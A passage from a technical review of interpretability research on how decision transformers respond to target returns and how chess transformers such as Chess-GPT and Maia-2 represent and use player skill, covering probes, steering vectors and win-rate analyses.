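| Return R | A, if α = 0.5 | A × R, if α = 0.5 | A, if α = −0.5 | A × R, if α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 3.52 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 9.93 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Bloom's one-layer agent has no LayerNorm, so the effect of an extreme target return depends on α. If α is positive, the return dominates the head's output and its effect grows without limit. If α is negative, the head ignores the return. Because α depends on the observation, the same target could dominate the decision in one situation and have no effect in another.

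The derivation also suggests a different reason for DT-Concat's collapse. Its merged token is the sum of a return part and an observation part. If the model keeps the standard normalisation, the token's length is fixed and a large return takes up nearly all of it. With an observation part of length 2 at right angles to u, the observation accounts for 71% of the token's length at R = 2, 24% at R = 8 and 6% at R = 32. The network would lose most of its information about the robot's posture. Normalising the two parts separately before joining them would test this explanation. If DT-Concat then levelled off, the collapse would have come from losing the observation rather than from an inability to ignore the return.

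RvS probably fails differently. Its hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As ω increases, the units that depend on it directly eventually stay either on or off, and so do the units in later layers. The output then changes linearly with ω, so unless the slope is zero, the forces grow with ω until they reach the motors' limits.

Researchers could distinguish between the possible causes of a standard decision transformer's plateau by taking measurements inside the model. They would hold the history fixed and raise the target return above that of the best recorded episode.

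| Cause of the plateau | Attention to return tokens | Vector that heads write from them |
|---|---|---|
| The network makes little use of any return | low at every target | hardly changes at any target |
| The network ignores unfamiliar returns | falls beyond the training range | shrinks towards zero |
| LayerNorm limits the return token | levels off | changes within the range, then levels off |

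### Training for excessive targets

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a remedy with two parts. One changes how often the network sees each episode. They sort the episodes into 20 bins by return and sample a bin with probability

P(bin) ∝ f / (f + λ) × e^(−(best return − bin's average return) / κ)

where f is the share of episodes in the bin. The exponential factor favours bins near the best return, and the fraction keeps a nearly empty bin from dominating training. They set λ to 0.01 and κ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile.

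The other part, spelled out for RvS, is a penalty that makes the network act sensibly when the target return is too high. The method takes episodes from the top 5% by return and adds the same random amount to every return-to-go in an episode, enough to raise its total return to at least the highest in the dataset. The network must still predict the recorded action, so it learns to act as in the best episodes whenever the target return is too high.

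The remedy raised RvS's average score over the nine robot datasets from 64.6 to 76.5 (18%) and the decision transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9 (8%). About 70% of RvS's gain came from HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the penalty alone raised the score from 16.2 to 40.7, while the new sampling alone lowered it to 4.0. For the decision transformer, which already had a plateau, nearly half of the gain came from Hopper's medium-replay data, where the score rose from 56.4 to 76.9.

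Capping targets at the best return in the dataset would be simpler, but it would rule out extrapolation, and the cap could still be too high. On Walker2d's medium data, RvS did best with a target of only 0.8 times the best return. Nguyen and colleagues set targets at five times the best recorded return on the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest. RvS with the full remedy far exceeded the best recorded return on both games, so an agent penalized for straying from the data can still achieve returns higher than any in it.

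Yang and Zhang also train their network on returns that no episode earned, by adding random amounts to the return tokens. Nguyen and colleagues require the network to choose the same action at the higher return, but Yang and Zhang let the action change as long as a second network, the critic, does not rate the new one as worse. They prove that as the target return grows without limit, their model chooses the action the critic rates highest. So in principle, an extremely high target would produce the best play rather than erratic behaviour.

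The theorem assumes that the recorded data cover every possible action and that the critic's ratings are fixed. Robot data cover only a small part of the possible forces, and a critic can be badly wrong about actions missing from its training data. The penalty is also zero for a network that ignores its target, since its actions don't get worse when the target rises. The network therefore has to learn to respond to the target from the imitation part of training, while the penalty keeps higher targets from producing worse actions.

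### When a high return requires luck

So far, the achieved return has been the measure of how well a model follows its target. This can mislead in a random environment, because the return also depends on chance. Suppose a recorded agent chose evenly among three bets. The steady bet always gives 2 points. The other two each have two equally likely outcomes: the mild bet gives 2 or −4, and the wild bet gives 8 or −12. A model that learned this data perfectly would behave as follows.

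| Target return | Model's choice | Average achieved return |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | wild | −2 |
| −4 | mild | −1 |
| 2 | steady two times in three, otherwise mild | 1 |
| 8 | wild | −2 |

At a target of 2, the model sometimes takes the mild bet because a third of the recorded returns of 2 came from it. The calibration curve rises and then falls, much as it does when RvS collapses, but here every target is in the training data and the model conditions on each one correctly. The lowest and highest targets produce the same average return, so someone who compared only those two might conclude that the model ignores its target.

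The opposite error is also possible, because a robot that already runs as fast as it can may change its movements when the target rises without earning a higher return. Comparing actions, as in the experiment outlined for the Ant agent, avoids both errors. Luck is unlikely to explain RvS's collapse, however, because the robot simulations have almost no randomness after the starting position.

*ACT* (2023) gives another example of a decision transformer counting on luck. Each move loses a point, and the model keeps heading right towards the goal even though the route is risky. *ACT* proposes replacing the return with an action's estimated advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. This failed when the advantages were estimated for the random policy that had collected the data, but worked when they were estimated for an already improved policy.

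*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies a model that imitates the recorded choices whose reward exceeded some threshold. It shows that raising the threshold can improve the model's choices at first and then make them worse. In Russo's example, the model chooses among 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One option nearly always gives about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or close to 1.

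At a threshold of 0.8, the good option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one (with both beta distribution parameters at 0.5) about 30%, so imitating success favours the good option. At 0.99, the good option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one 6.4%, so the model moves away from the best choice and its average payoff drops below that of choosing at random.

### When a weak response is correct

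Russo's main result concerns models that imitate the actions from successful episodes, as a decision transformer does with a target of 1 when the only possible returns are 0 and 1. It relates how much such a model improves to how much the choice of action affected success in the data. He calls the latter the action-influence of a state:

I = (standard deviation of success rates / average success rate)²

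Both statistics weight each action by how often the recorded agent chose it. At the fork in the corridor, the agent turned right 40% of the time, and turning right succeeded in 75% of episodes, compared with 10% for turning left. The average success rate is 36%, and the action-influence is 0.1014 / 0.1296 = 0.78. A model conditioned on success succeeds 64% of the time, a relative improvement of 0.78. Russo proves that the action-influence also equals the size of the change in the policy, measured by χ² divergence, a standard statistical distance.

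The result means that a model can respond very little to the target and still be exactly right. In Russo's example, the recorded agent chose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the probability of choosing the better option only from 50% to 50.5%, and the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. If the recorded agent always chose the same action in a given state, the action-influence is zero and the ideal model doesn't respond to the target at all in that state.

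Each medium dataset comes from a single policy, whose actions may vary too little to produce a wide range of returns. Even an ideal decision transformer trained on such data would not respond strongly to its target return, so a weak response does not prove that the network ignores the return token.

Russo's guarantees apply only to a model that has learned the success-conditioned choices exactly, and only when the training data contains some successful episodes to imitate. If the target is above the best recorded return, the data contains no such episodes, so the guarantees do not apply.

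### Robustness or loss of control

A model that responds only weakly to its target return is convenient for a user who just wants strong play, because setting the target too high does no harm, but it is useless to a user who wants a robot to run at half speed. Yang and Zhang's results show that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a model follows its target. In the table, QT and QCS are decision transformers that learn to choose the actions a critic rates highest. The last column gives the root mean square error described earlier.

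| Model | Average score at a high target | Average error across targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Yang and Zhang's model | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score well because they aim for high returns whatever the target, which also makes them the least controllable. Yang and Zhang's model has both the highest score and the smallest error, so a model can perform well at high targets and still follow lower ones.

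The error figures need some interpretation, because the targets run evenly from 0 to 100 on every dataset. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the standard model scores 42.6 when asked for a high return. An agent that always scored 42.6 and ignored its target would have an error of

√(100² / 12 + (50 − 42.6)²) = 29.8

An agent that matched every target up to 42.6, the limit of its ability, and then levelled off would have an error of 25.1. That is less than 5 points lower than the error of an agent that ignored the target completely. The standard model's error is 29.2, close to that of an agent that ignores the target, while the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer's is 25.2. Other patterns of behaviour could give the same averages, but Yang and Zhang also report that HalfCheetah models hardly react to changes in the target.

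The results differ on the medium-expert data, which come from two policies. There the standard model scores 86.8 at a high target. Its error is 19.8, whereas an agent that always scored 86.8 would have an error of 46.8, so the model clearly responds to the target. But an agent that could score only 42.6 or 86.8, and switched at the target halfway between them, would have an error of 18.4. The standard model may therefore do little more than choose between the two recorded policies.

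Yang and Zhang's model has an error of only 1.2 on this dataset, which it could not achieve by switching between two levels. They also recorded the robot's speed, which shows the target's effect more directly than the return does, and found that the robot ran faster as the target rose. They then tested the model on a task it had not trained on, running at a specified speed, and controlled it only through the return token. It averaged −142 points per episode, compared with −765 for the standard decision transformer.

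## A chess model that infers how strong the players are

Every agent so far received its target as a number, but Chess-GPT, a transformer trained on written records of chess games, receives only the moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that the model still estimates how strong the players are, and that raising or lowering this estimate changes how well it plays. The effect was most striking in games that began with random moves, where adding a skill vector raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

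### Why a move predictor estimates skill

Chess-GPT comes in two sizes, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both learned from the same 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. Each game is a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", every character is a token, and the only task is to predict the next character. The models never see a board, a list of rules or a player's rating. (Maia-2, by contrast, receives the ratings as an input.)

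A model plays by continuing the text of the current game. Karvonen tested his models against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, level 0, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo. In one test, the 16-layer model scored 64% and the 8-layer model 46%, with a draw counting as half a win. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. He also checked 100 games and found that by the tenth turn none of them still matched any game in the training data, so memorised games cannot explain the results.

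As with a decision transformer, this training does not reward good play, and the best prediction depends on how strong the players probably are. Suppose half the players are strong and half are weak, and White can take a pawn offered as bait. Strong players take it 10% of the time and weak players 60%, so a model with no information about the players should predict a capture with a probability of 35%. Now suppose White has already made a mistake that weak players make 30% of the time and strong players 5%. The chance that White is weak rises to 86%, and the chance of a capture to 53%. A model that keeps track of skill therefore predicts moves better, even though estimating skill is not part of its training objective.

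The same reasoning implies that such a model will play badly if the game so far looks bad. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar say that another transformer trained on human games plays stronger moves after skilful-looking play and weaker moves after poor play. They attribute this to the training but do not measure the effect.

### Finding the estimate with a probe

Lichess records players' ratings, so Karvonen could train linear probes to predict White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. His first probe predicted the rating as a number and missed by 150 points on average. This error is hard to interpret because most of the ratings lay between 1550 and 1900. If the ratings were normally distributed with half of them in that range, always guessing the average would miss by only about 207 points. A probe on a network with random weights missed by 215.

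He then gave the probe an easier question, whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050, and left out everyone in between.

| Model | Accuracy with trained weights | Accuracy with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

An untrained network still passes on its input in scrambled form, so its probe can probably use surface clues, such as which characters appear more often in strong players' games. Training the 16-layer model lowered the probe's error rate from 30.7% to 9.5%, which is good evidence that the trained model makes skill easier to read. It does not show that the model can distinguish a 1700 player from a 1900 player, because the probe's task did not require that distinction.

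The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen's probes for the board position peaked at about layer 12 of 16. They use the same method and identify up to 99.6% of squares correctly. He suggests that the model works out the position and some candidate moves in parallel with estimating skill, and that the estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers. Davis and Sukthankar's results loosely fit this explanation. Their 12-layer model often identified several plausible moves early on, but the best one typically emerged in the last three layers.

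The location of the peak is weak evidence for this account, though. Activations near the output largely encode the next move, and a probe could infer the player's strength from the quality of that move. The probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen found peculiar and did not explain. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a similar model computes the board position. There is no comparable account of the skill estimate, so it is unclear which attention heads compute it.

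### Building and adding the skill vector

To test whether the model uses its estimate, Karvonen computed a skill vector v at each layer, the average activation over 2,000 games by strong players minus the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, again between turns 25 and 35. He then steered the model with αv, where a positive α should strengthen play and a negative α should weaken it. In practice he added αv to a constant term in the layer's MLP, which has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream and costs no extra computation. The vector therefore applies at every token of the game, including the opponent's moves and the turns before 25. These are the settings that worked best:

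| Model | To strengthen play | To weaken play |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | α = 0.1 at layers 11 to 15 | α = −0.1 at layers 1 to 15 |
| 8 layers | α = 0.1 at layers 4 to 7 | α = −0.2 at layers 3 to 7 |

The additions accumulate from layer to layer. If v were the same at every layer, the strengthening setting for the 16-layer model would add half the average gap between strong and weak games, while the weakening setting would subtract one and a half times that gap. The early layers probably contain less of the skill estimate, so the two settings likely differ by less than this, but they are still unequal in size.

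Karvonen also built a vector from the probe by subtracting its weights for "low skill" from its weights for "high skill". He reports that the vector from average activations was more successful in every test. On random boards, the 8-layer model won 31.3% of games with the average-activation vector and 24.7% with the probe vector, but the 16-layer model's win rates were close, at 43.2% and 42.2%. When the aim was to weaken play from the standard position, however, the probe vector had the larger effect, lowering the 16-layer model's win rate to 7.9%, compared with 11.9% for the average-activation vector.

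### Win rates with and without the vector

Karvonen had each version of the models play 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 from the standard position and another 5,000 from positions reached after 20 random moves, counting both sides. Stockfish could examine up to 100,000 positions per move. He stopped games after 90 turns, because the model cannot process a longer record, and awarded the win to any side that was ahead by more than a pawn in Stockfish's evaluation.

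| Model | Board | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 2.6 times" is the ratio 43.2 / 16.7 = 2.59. The ratio for the 8-layer model is 1.99. These ratios look large because the starting values are low. On the standard board, the 16-layer model's win rate grew by a factor of only 1.04.

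Elo differences make the rows easier to compare. A win rate p corresponds to a lead over Stockfish of

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

which gives these changes in strength:

| Model | Board | Effect of adding | Effect of subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | standard | +23 | −492 |
| 8 layers | standard | +36 | −491 |
| 16 layers | random | +232 | −202 |
| 8 layers | random | +155 | −279 |

The vector could hardly improve the model's play on the standard board but could make it far worse. On random boards, it could improve play much more and harm it less. This pattern is expected if the model's skill estimate is near the top of its useful range in an ordinary game and near the bottom after a random opening. The pattern doesn't prove this, because a model that plays badly for any other reason would also have less room to get worse.

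Some of the large losses could be due to damage to the model, especially as the settings used to weaken it were stronger than those used to strengthen it. Karvonen guarded against this by requiring at least 98% of moves to remain legal, but this is a loose condition. If an illegal move lost the game, a model with 2% illegal moves would get through 40 moves without one only 45% of the time, compared with 92% at the usual rate of 0.2%.

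### Choosing the strength of an edit

Karvonen tried various layers and scales, though not exhaustively, and reported the best result for each type of intervention. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) warns that the best scores over such a grid can overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. If ten settings with no effect each played 5,000 games from the standard position, chance alone would typically put the best of them about one point above the true win rate. That could account for part of the 2.7-point gain on the standard board, but very little of the 26.5-point gain on random boards.

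The choice of setting may even have lowered the standard-board result. Karvonen lists only one strengthening setting per model, and he used random boards to judge the strengthening vectors derived from the probe. If he also used random boards to choose the setting for the vectors derived from averages, a search on standard boards might have found a better one.

Later work on chess transformers has studied scale more closely, but for edits to the board position rather than to skill. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, took a 12-layer model and erased the piece it was about to move from its internal picture of the board. They then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without that piece. The vector's length was a multiple η of the length of the normalised activation, and they tried values of η from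 0 to 2 over the first 25 moves of 500 games. The best value at move x was close to

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

This is 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and 0.30 from about the fifth on. The edit succeeded about 92% of the time with a suitable η, but values outside a narrow range spoiled it. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each new token changes the residual stream proportionally less than the ones before it, and that later activations hold finer detail, which a large vector overwrites.

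If skill edits behaved the same way, Karvonen's use of one scale throughout the game would do little harm on random boards, where play starts after the curve has flattened. But evidence about a player's strength builds up move by move, so overriding the model's firm estimate late in a game could take a larger edit than overriding its vague estimate early on. Measuring the best α separately for each stage of the game would show whether it does.

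Karvonen compared his vectors with no intervention and with each other, but not with an unrelated vector of the same size, which would test whether the vector's direction matters. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) made that comparison for board edits in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. A random vector left the model's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for a probe vector of equal length. When they used vectors built with sparse autoencoders, the model gave about 41% of its probability to moves that were legal on the edited board, practically the same as with no edit. With ordinary linear probes, it gave those moves 88%.

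Random vectors are an easy test to pass, however. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines how another chess transformer represents pins, where a piece cannot move because it shields its king from attack. Shifting activations along the pin direction changed the model's evaluation of positions. But an equally large shift along a placebo direction, which represented the broader idea of a king in line with an attacking piece, had a larger effect, although the two directions were nearly at right angles. The model's recommended move also rarely changed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise argues for controls specific to the direction under test. For the skill vector, a good placebo would separate common openings from rare ones among players of equal rating. If adding this placebo also improved play on random boards, the skill vector's benefit would have come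 from making the game look normal rather than from making the players look strong.

### Do random openings make the model expect weak play?

Karvonen's explanation for the poor results on random boards is that players who open with random moves are probably weak, so a good predictor continues with weak moves. A simple calculation supports this. If each random move is three times as likely from a weak player as from a strong one, ten such moves by White multiply the odds that White is weak by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

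He tested the idea by running the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The result agrees with the explanation, but the probe was trained on ordinary games and had only two possible outputs, "low" and "high". It might classify activations from very strange games as low for reasons unrelated to skill. The moves after the opening could matter too. If players about as strong as Stockfish level 0 made them, the probe could have been detecting weak play in those moves. Running it on games between the same players from the standard starting position would show how much the opening itself contributes.

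The low class also covers every rating below 1550, and the explanation probably requires a skill estimate much lower than that. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models of the same size as the larger Chess-GPT on games by players rated below 1000 or below 1300, again without showing them any ratings. When the models nearly always chose their most probable move, they reached a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them would choose is often better than the move a typical one makes. A model that estimated the players to be ordinary weak ones and played their most common moves therefore wouldn't necessarily play terribly. If the skill estimate is to explain most of the collapse, Chess-GPT may have to estimate that the players are choosing moves almost at random, because such players don't tend to agree on a good move.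 A probe that placed players on a finer scale could check this.

A commenter suggested a different reason for the low scores. Twenty random moves might leave one side far ahead by luck, which would push the result of any pairing towards 50%. If so, even a fully restored model might score only about 43.2%. In response, Karvonen had different levels of Stockfish play each other. The table shows the stronger side's win rate, with 5,000 games per entry and a margin of error of about one point.

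| Pairing | Standard board | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

Twenty random moves did not shrink the gap between the stronger and weaker sides in either pairing, and in one they widened it. The stronger side always had White, and Karvonen noted that a random position may favour whoever moves first. A pull towards 50% could not have explained the original drop, because the 8-layer model's win rate started at 49.6% and fell to 15.7%. The experiment suggests that a player of Chess-GPT's normal strength would still win well over half its games on random boards, so even with the vector the model fell short of its normal strength.

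Unfamiliar positions are the most likely cause of that shortfall. Some of what the model learned about chess may not apply to boards that no sensible game produces. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports that a larger model, with 270 million parameters, found good moves in puzzles unlike its training data. It also adapted its basic strategy to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, but played worse there than programs that search ahead. Unfamiliar positions can therefore weaken a chess transformer's play without ruining it. Karvonen's companion post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, leaves open whether the remaining gap comes from poor generalisation or from the crudeness of the vector.

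An experiment could separate the effect of the game's history from that of the position. After 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8, all the pieces are back where they started and it is White's turn, but each player has wasted two moves. If Chess-GPT infers skill from the history, it should play worse from here than from a fresh start. Adding more pointless knight moves would test whether its play declines step by step. The board probes would show whether the odd history had merely confused the model about where the pieces were.

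This result could have turned out differently. Davis and colleagues found that when different move sequences led to the same position, their model's activations were more similar than chance would predict, and increasingly so in deeper layers. If Chess-GPT's activations depended only on the position, they could not record whether the players had blundered on the way there. But the activations Davis and colleagues compared were similar, not identical, and the remaining differences could include an estimate of skill.

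### Restoring ability and adding it

The vector raised the win rate 2.6-fold by restoring some of the strength that random openings had suppressed, rather than by lifting the model above its usual level. The 16-layer model's win rate fell 52.9 percentage points when the openings became random, and the vector recovered 26.5 of them, or 50%. The 8-layer model recovered 46%. Measured in Elo, the models recovered 55% and 54% of their losses, respectively. Karvonen suggests that the larger model gained more because it has more latent ability. The Elo figures agree in a simple sense, since the larger model lost more and recovered about the same proportion.

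This recovery shows that the network could play much better on random boards than it did by default. It does not show that the vector taught the model anything. On the standard board, where nothing suppressed the model's play, the vector added 23 Elo points to the larger model and 36 to the smaller one.

Karvonen says these gains are small because the games in the training data had an average rating of 1,690, which is above the models' own strength. In an ordinary game the model is already predicting players better than itself, so raising its estimate of their skill cannot help much. Elo ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable, so the size of the gap between the players and the models is uncertain.

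*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication, though it tested the model but not the vector. The 16-layer Chess-GPT played Stockfish level 0 from the standard position, winning 42.1% of its games and drawing 24.0%, for a score of 54.1%. This was well below Karvonen's 69.6%. The model played both colours, and a single illegal move lost the game. Blocking illegal moves in five later versions of the model raised scores by 11 to 15 points, so forfeits could explain much of the difference.

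Those later versions show that Chess-GPT had room to improve on the standard board. Frisoni and colleagues trained ten copies of it further, each on one grandmaster's games, and the copies' scores rose to between 57.8% and 65.6%, a gain of roughly 26 to 84 Elo points. Even the weakest copy gained slightly more than the same model had gained from the skill vector in Karvonen's tests. The extra training may have added chess knowledge, or it may have taught the model to predict strong players' moves in every game. Starting games with 20 random moves could help distinguish these explanations. A copy that always predicts a grandmaster's moves should lose much less strength after such an opening than the original did, while a copy that had only learned better moves would still play worse because random moves suggest weak players.

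### An Othello model with an invented player type

Nobody knows exactly how skill affects the moves in a human chess game, so it is hard to judge what the skill vector changes. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin avoided this problem by inventing the hidden trait. He generated 5 million Othello games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. He then trained an 8-layer transformer to predict the moves without giving it the players' favoured corners.

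The model detected the bias within the first few moves, and a linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. But a probe on a second model, trained on games without any bias, reached 93%. Its training gave it no reason to represent player types, but it did represent the board, and a cluster of pieces in one corner shows which corner the player favours.

Steering worked only partly. With some tuning, Baldwin could change the model's top choice from a move near the top left to one near the top right, but the original move still ranked above the remaining legal moves. He found no setting that shifted the preference from the top left to the bottom right. Larger vectors made the model give similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not. The intervention also immediately disrupted the model's representation of the board, which later layers then restored. This may explain why steering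 in the early layers alone had no visible effect. Player type and board position were so closely correlated in the training games that the model, or the probe, had not fully separated them.

The skill vector could have the same flaw, because strong and weak players reach different kinds of positions by turn 25. Baldwin's comparison model is a stricter control than a network with random weights, which cannot represent the board well. For Chess-GPT, the nearest equivalent would be a model trained on games between players of similar strength, such as those Zhang and colleagues trained on games with a rating cap. If a probe on one of these models separated players below 1550 from those above 2050 almost as well as Chess-GPT's probe did, much of the latter's 90.5% accuracy would come from the positions rather than from an estimate of skill.

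Any improvement in play would raise win rates, so they cannot show on their own that the vector shifts the model from one type of player to another. A more specific test would be to have the model predict moves in new games by human players. If the vector does shift the type of player, adding it should make the model better at predicting the moves of players rated above 2050 and worse at predicting those of players below 1550, and subtracting it should do the reverse. There would be no reason to expect this pattern in ordinary games if the vector only repaired the model's play after strange openings.

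## A chess model that is told the player's rating

Karvonen's Chess-GPT has to infer the players' strength from their moves. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a chess model that takes both players' ratings and the current board as input, but not the earlier moves.

At a low rating, Maia-2 sometimes predicts a serious mistake in a position where it predicts the best move at a high rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether the low rating removes the relevant chess knowledge or changes how the network uses it, and they favour the latter. Their experiments give good evidence that many facts about the board remain in the network at low ratings, but do not show how a low rating produces the mistake.

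### How the rating enters the network

Maia-2 predicts the move that a human with a given rating would play, mistakes included. It was trained on 169 million Lichess games. It groups ratings into 11 categories, with one for ratings below 1100, one for 2000 and above, and nine 100-point bands in between. Each category has a skill embedding, a learned vector of 128 numbers. Tang and colleagues chose categories over a plain number because players' decisions do not change in proportion to their ratings. Categories also prevent a user from commanding a level outside the training range, since ratings of 2000 and 2800 select the same embedding.

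A convolutional network, a type often used for images, first processes the board without receiving the ratings. It produces eight feature maps, each with one number per square, and the model turns each map into a token. Each token therefore represents a pattern over the whole board rather than a square or a move.

Two transformer blocks then process the eight tokens, and the ratings enter there. In each attention head, a learned matrix W turns the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent into a vector s, which the model adds to every token's query:

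s = (e_player, e_opponent) · W

new query(i) = query(i) + s

After the second block, the model averages the tokens into a vector z of 1,024 numbers. A linear layer, here called the move layer, converts z into a logit for every move. The move layer is the same at every rating and has no rating input of its own.

Queries affect only the QK part of a head, which sets what the head reads. If A(i,j) is the attention weight that token i would give token j without the skill term, the term changes it to

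A′(i,j) ∝ A(i,j) × e^(s · k(j) / 8)

where k(j) is the key of token j and 8 is the square root of the head's width. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the eight tokens, so that each gets 12.5%. A skill term that adds 2 to one token's score raises that token's share to 51%.

In Maia-2, the rating changes how an attention head mixes the feature maps but adds nothing to the mixture, because there is no rating token for the head to copy. A return token in a decision transformer can both change the mixture and add to it. In Joseph Bloom's one-layer agent, the target return seemed to work partly by shifting attention between tokens, which is the only way the rating can act in Maia-2.

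Tang and colleagues tested this design by skipping the attention blocks and passing the skill embeddings and board features straight to the output layers. In a version of the model trained on less data, this reduced accuracy at predicting human moves only from 52.7% to 51.8%. If the simplified model kept a linear move layer, its ratings could only add a bonus to each move that was the same in every position, because a linear layer adds up the contributions of its inputs separately.

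A model that responds crudely to the rating loses little accuracy because most predictions hardly depend on the rating. When Tang and colleagues changed the rating of the player to move, Maia-2's predicted move changed in at most 22% of positions. When they changed the opponent's rating, it changed in at most 6%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model uses a rating, and the positions where the prediction changes are the informative ones.

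### The rating at which a blunder disappears

In one puzzle that Tang and colleagues describe, the player to move can checkmate in one move. As the rating rises from 1100 to 1900, the probability that Maia-2 assigns to the mating move increases from 0.22 to 0.45. It becomes the most probable move at 1500.

A position is called transitional if the model predicts a weaker move at every skill level up to some point and the best move at every level after it. About 22% of the sampled positions were transitional for Maia-2, compared with about 17% for the original Maia, a set of nine separate networks for different ratings. The difference was much larger when measuring how often the probability of the best move never fell as the rating rose. This was true in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for the original Maia. Sharing one set of weights across ratings evidently makes the model's predictions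 similar at neighbouring ratings.

Jiao and colleagues collected 2.28 million transitional positions from Lichess games. They kept the 1,147,280 in which the move at the lowest skill condition was a blunder, meaning it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. In an even position, that threshold equals a loss of a little over a pawn's worth of advantage under the Lichess formula they used.

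This model's switching threshold is called the transition point, the skill condition at which the best move becomes the model's first choice and stays there. Jiao and colleagues number the conditions from 0, for ratings below 1100, to 10, for ratings of 2000 and above. For the positions in their later experiments, the average transition point was 4.24, just above condition 4, which covers ratings of 1400–1499.

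There is a wide spread around the average. Below 1200, a band that combines the two lowest conditions, the model found the best move 14.4% of the time. Its accuracy at the lowest condition is zero by construction, so it must have been right about 29% of the time at 1100–1199. At 1800–1999 it was still wrong 10.6% of the time. As with the one-layer agent, the threshold depends on both the position and the command.

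The selection gives a clean contrast but limits the conclusions it supports. Maia-2 switches exactly once in every position, so the dataset cannot show how often it goes back and forth. It also solves every position at the top condition, so the results don't cover what a low rating does in positions that Maia-2 never solves.

### Reading chess concepts at every rating

If a low rating removed knowledge, chess concepts should be harder to read from the network's activations at low ratings. Jiao and colleagues tested this with linear probes. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) had used the same method to look for human concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

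They chose 172 concepts that a program can label as present or absent from the current board. Of these, 128 concern threats on particular squares, such as whether an opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. The others include pins, exposed kings, bishop pairs, open files and forks, in which one piece attacks two more valuable ones. The concepts are relevant to the blunders, since in 93.6% of the positions in the dataset, the low-rating move failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-rating move dealt with correctly.

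The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, skill condition and transformer block, using the average of the eight tokens as input. Each probe used up to 5,000 positions with the concept and an equal number without it. Average accuracy on new positions was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. The standard deviation of a concept's accuracy across the 11 skill conditions averaged only 0.57 percentage points. Probe accuracy also stayed near its maximum in the positions where the model's moves went from wrong to right.

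Each probe was trained on a single skill condition, so the network could still have stored a concept differently at different ratings even though accuracy was similar at all of them. Jiao and colleagues therefore applied each probe to the other conditions without retraining it. Average accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. Even probes trained at the highest condition and applied to the lowest were about 93% accurate, and those applied in the opposite direction were 94% to 95% accurate.

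These results strongly suggest that the network still represents threats and forks at low ratings, but the architecture made this outcome likely. The convolutional network processes the board before the ratings are introduced, so its output tokens are the same at every rating. The attention blocks then add to those tokens, and a concept would disappear only if the additions obscured it. Running the same 172 probes on the tokens before the first attention block would show how much of the 96% was already present.

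### Present but possibly weaker

Probe accuracy measures whether a concept can be read from the activations, not how strongly it influences them. Suppose a threat shifts the activations along some direction by 3 units at the top rating and 2 units at the lowest, with random variation of 0.4 units (one standard deviation). A probe with its cutoff halfway between the average activations with and without the threat would be more than 99% accurate at either rating. If the best move needed a shift of 2.5 units to outrank the blunder, the model would usually choose the best move at the top rating and the blunder at the lowest.

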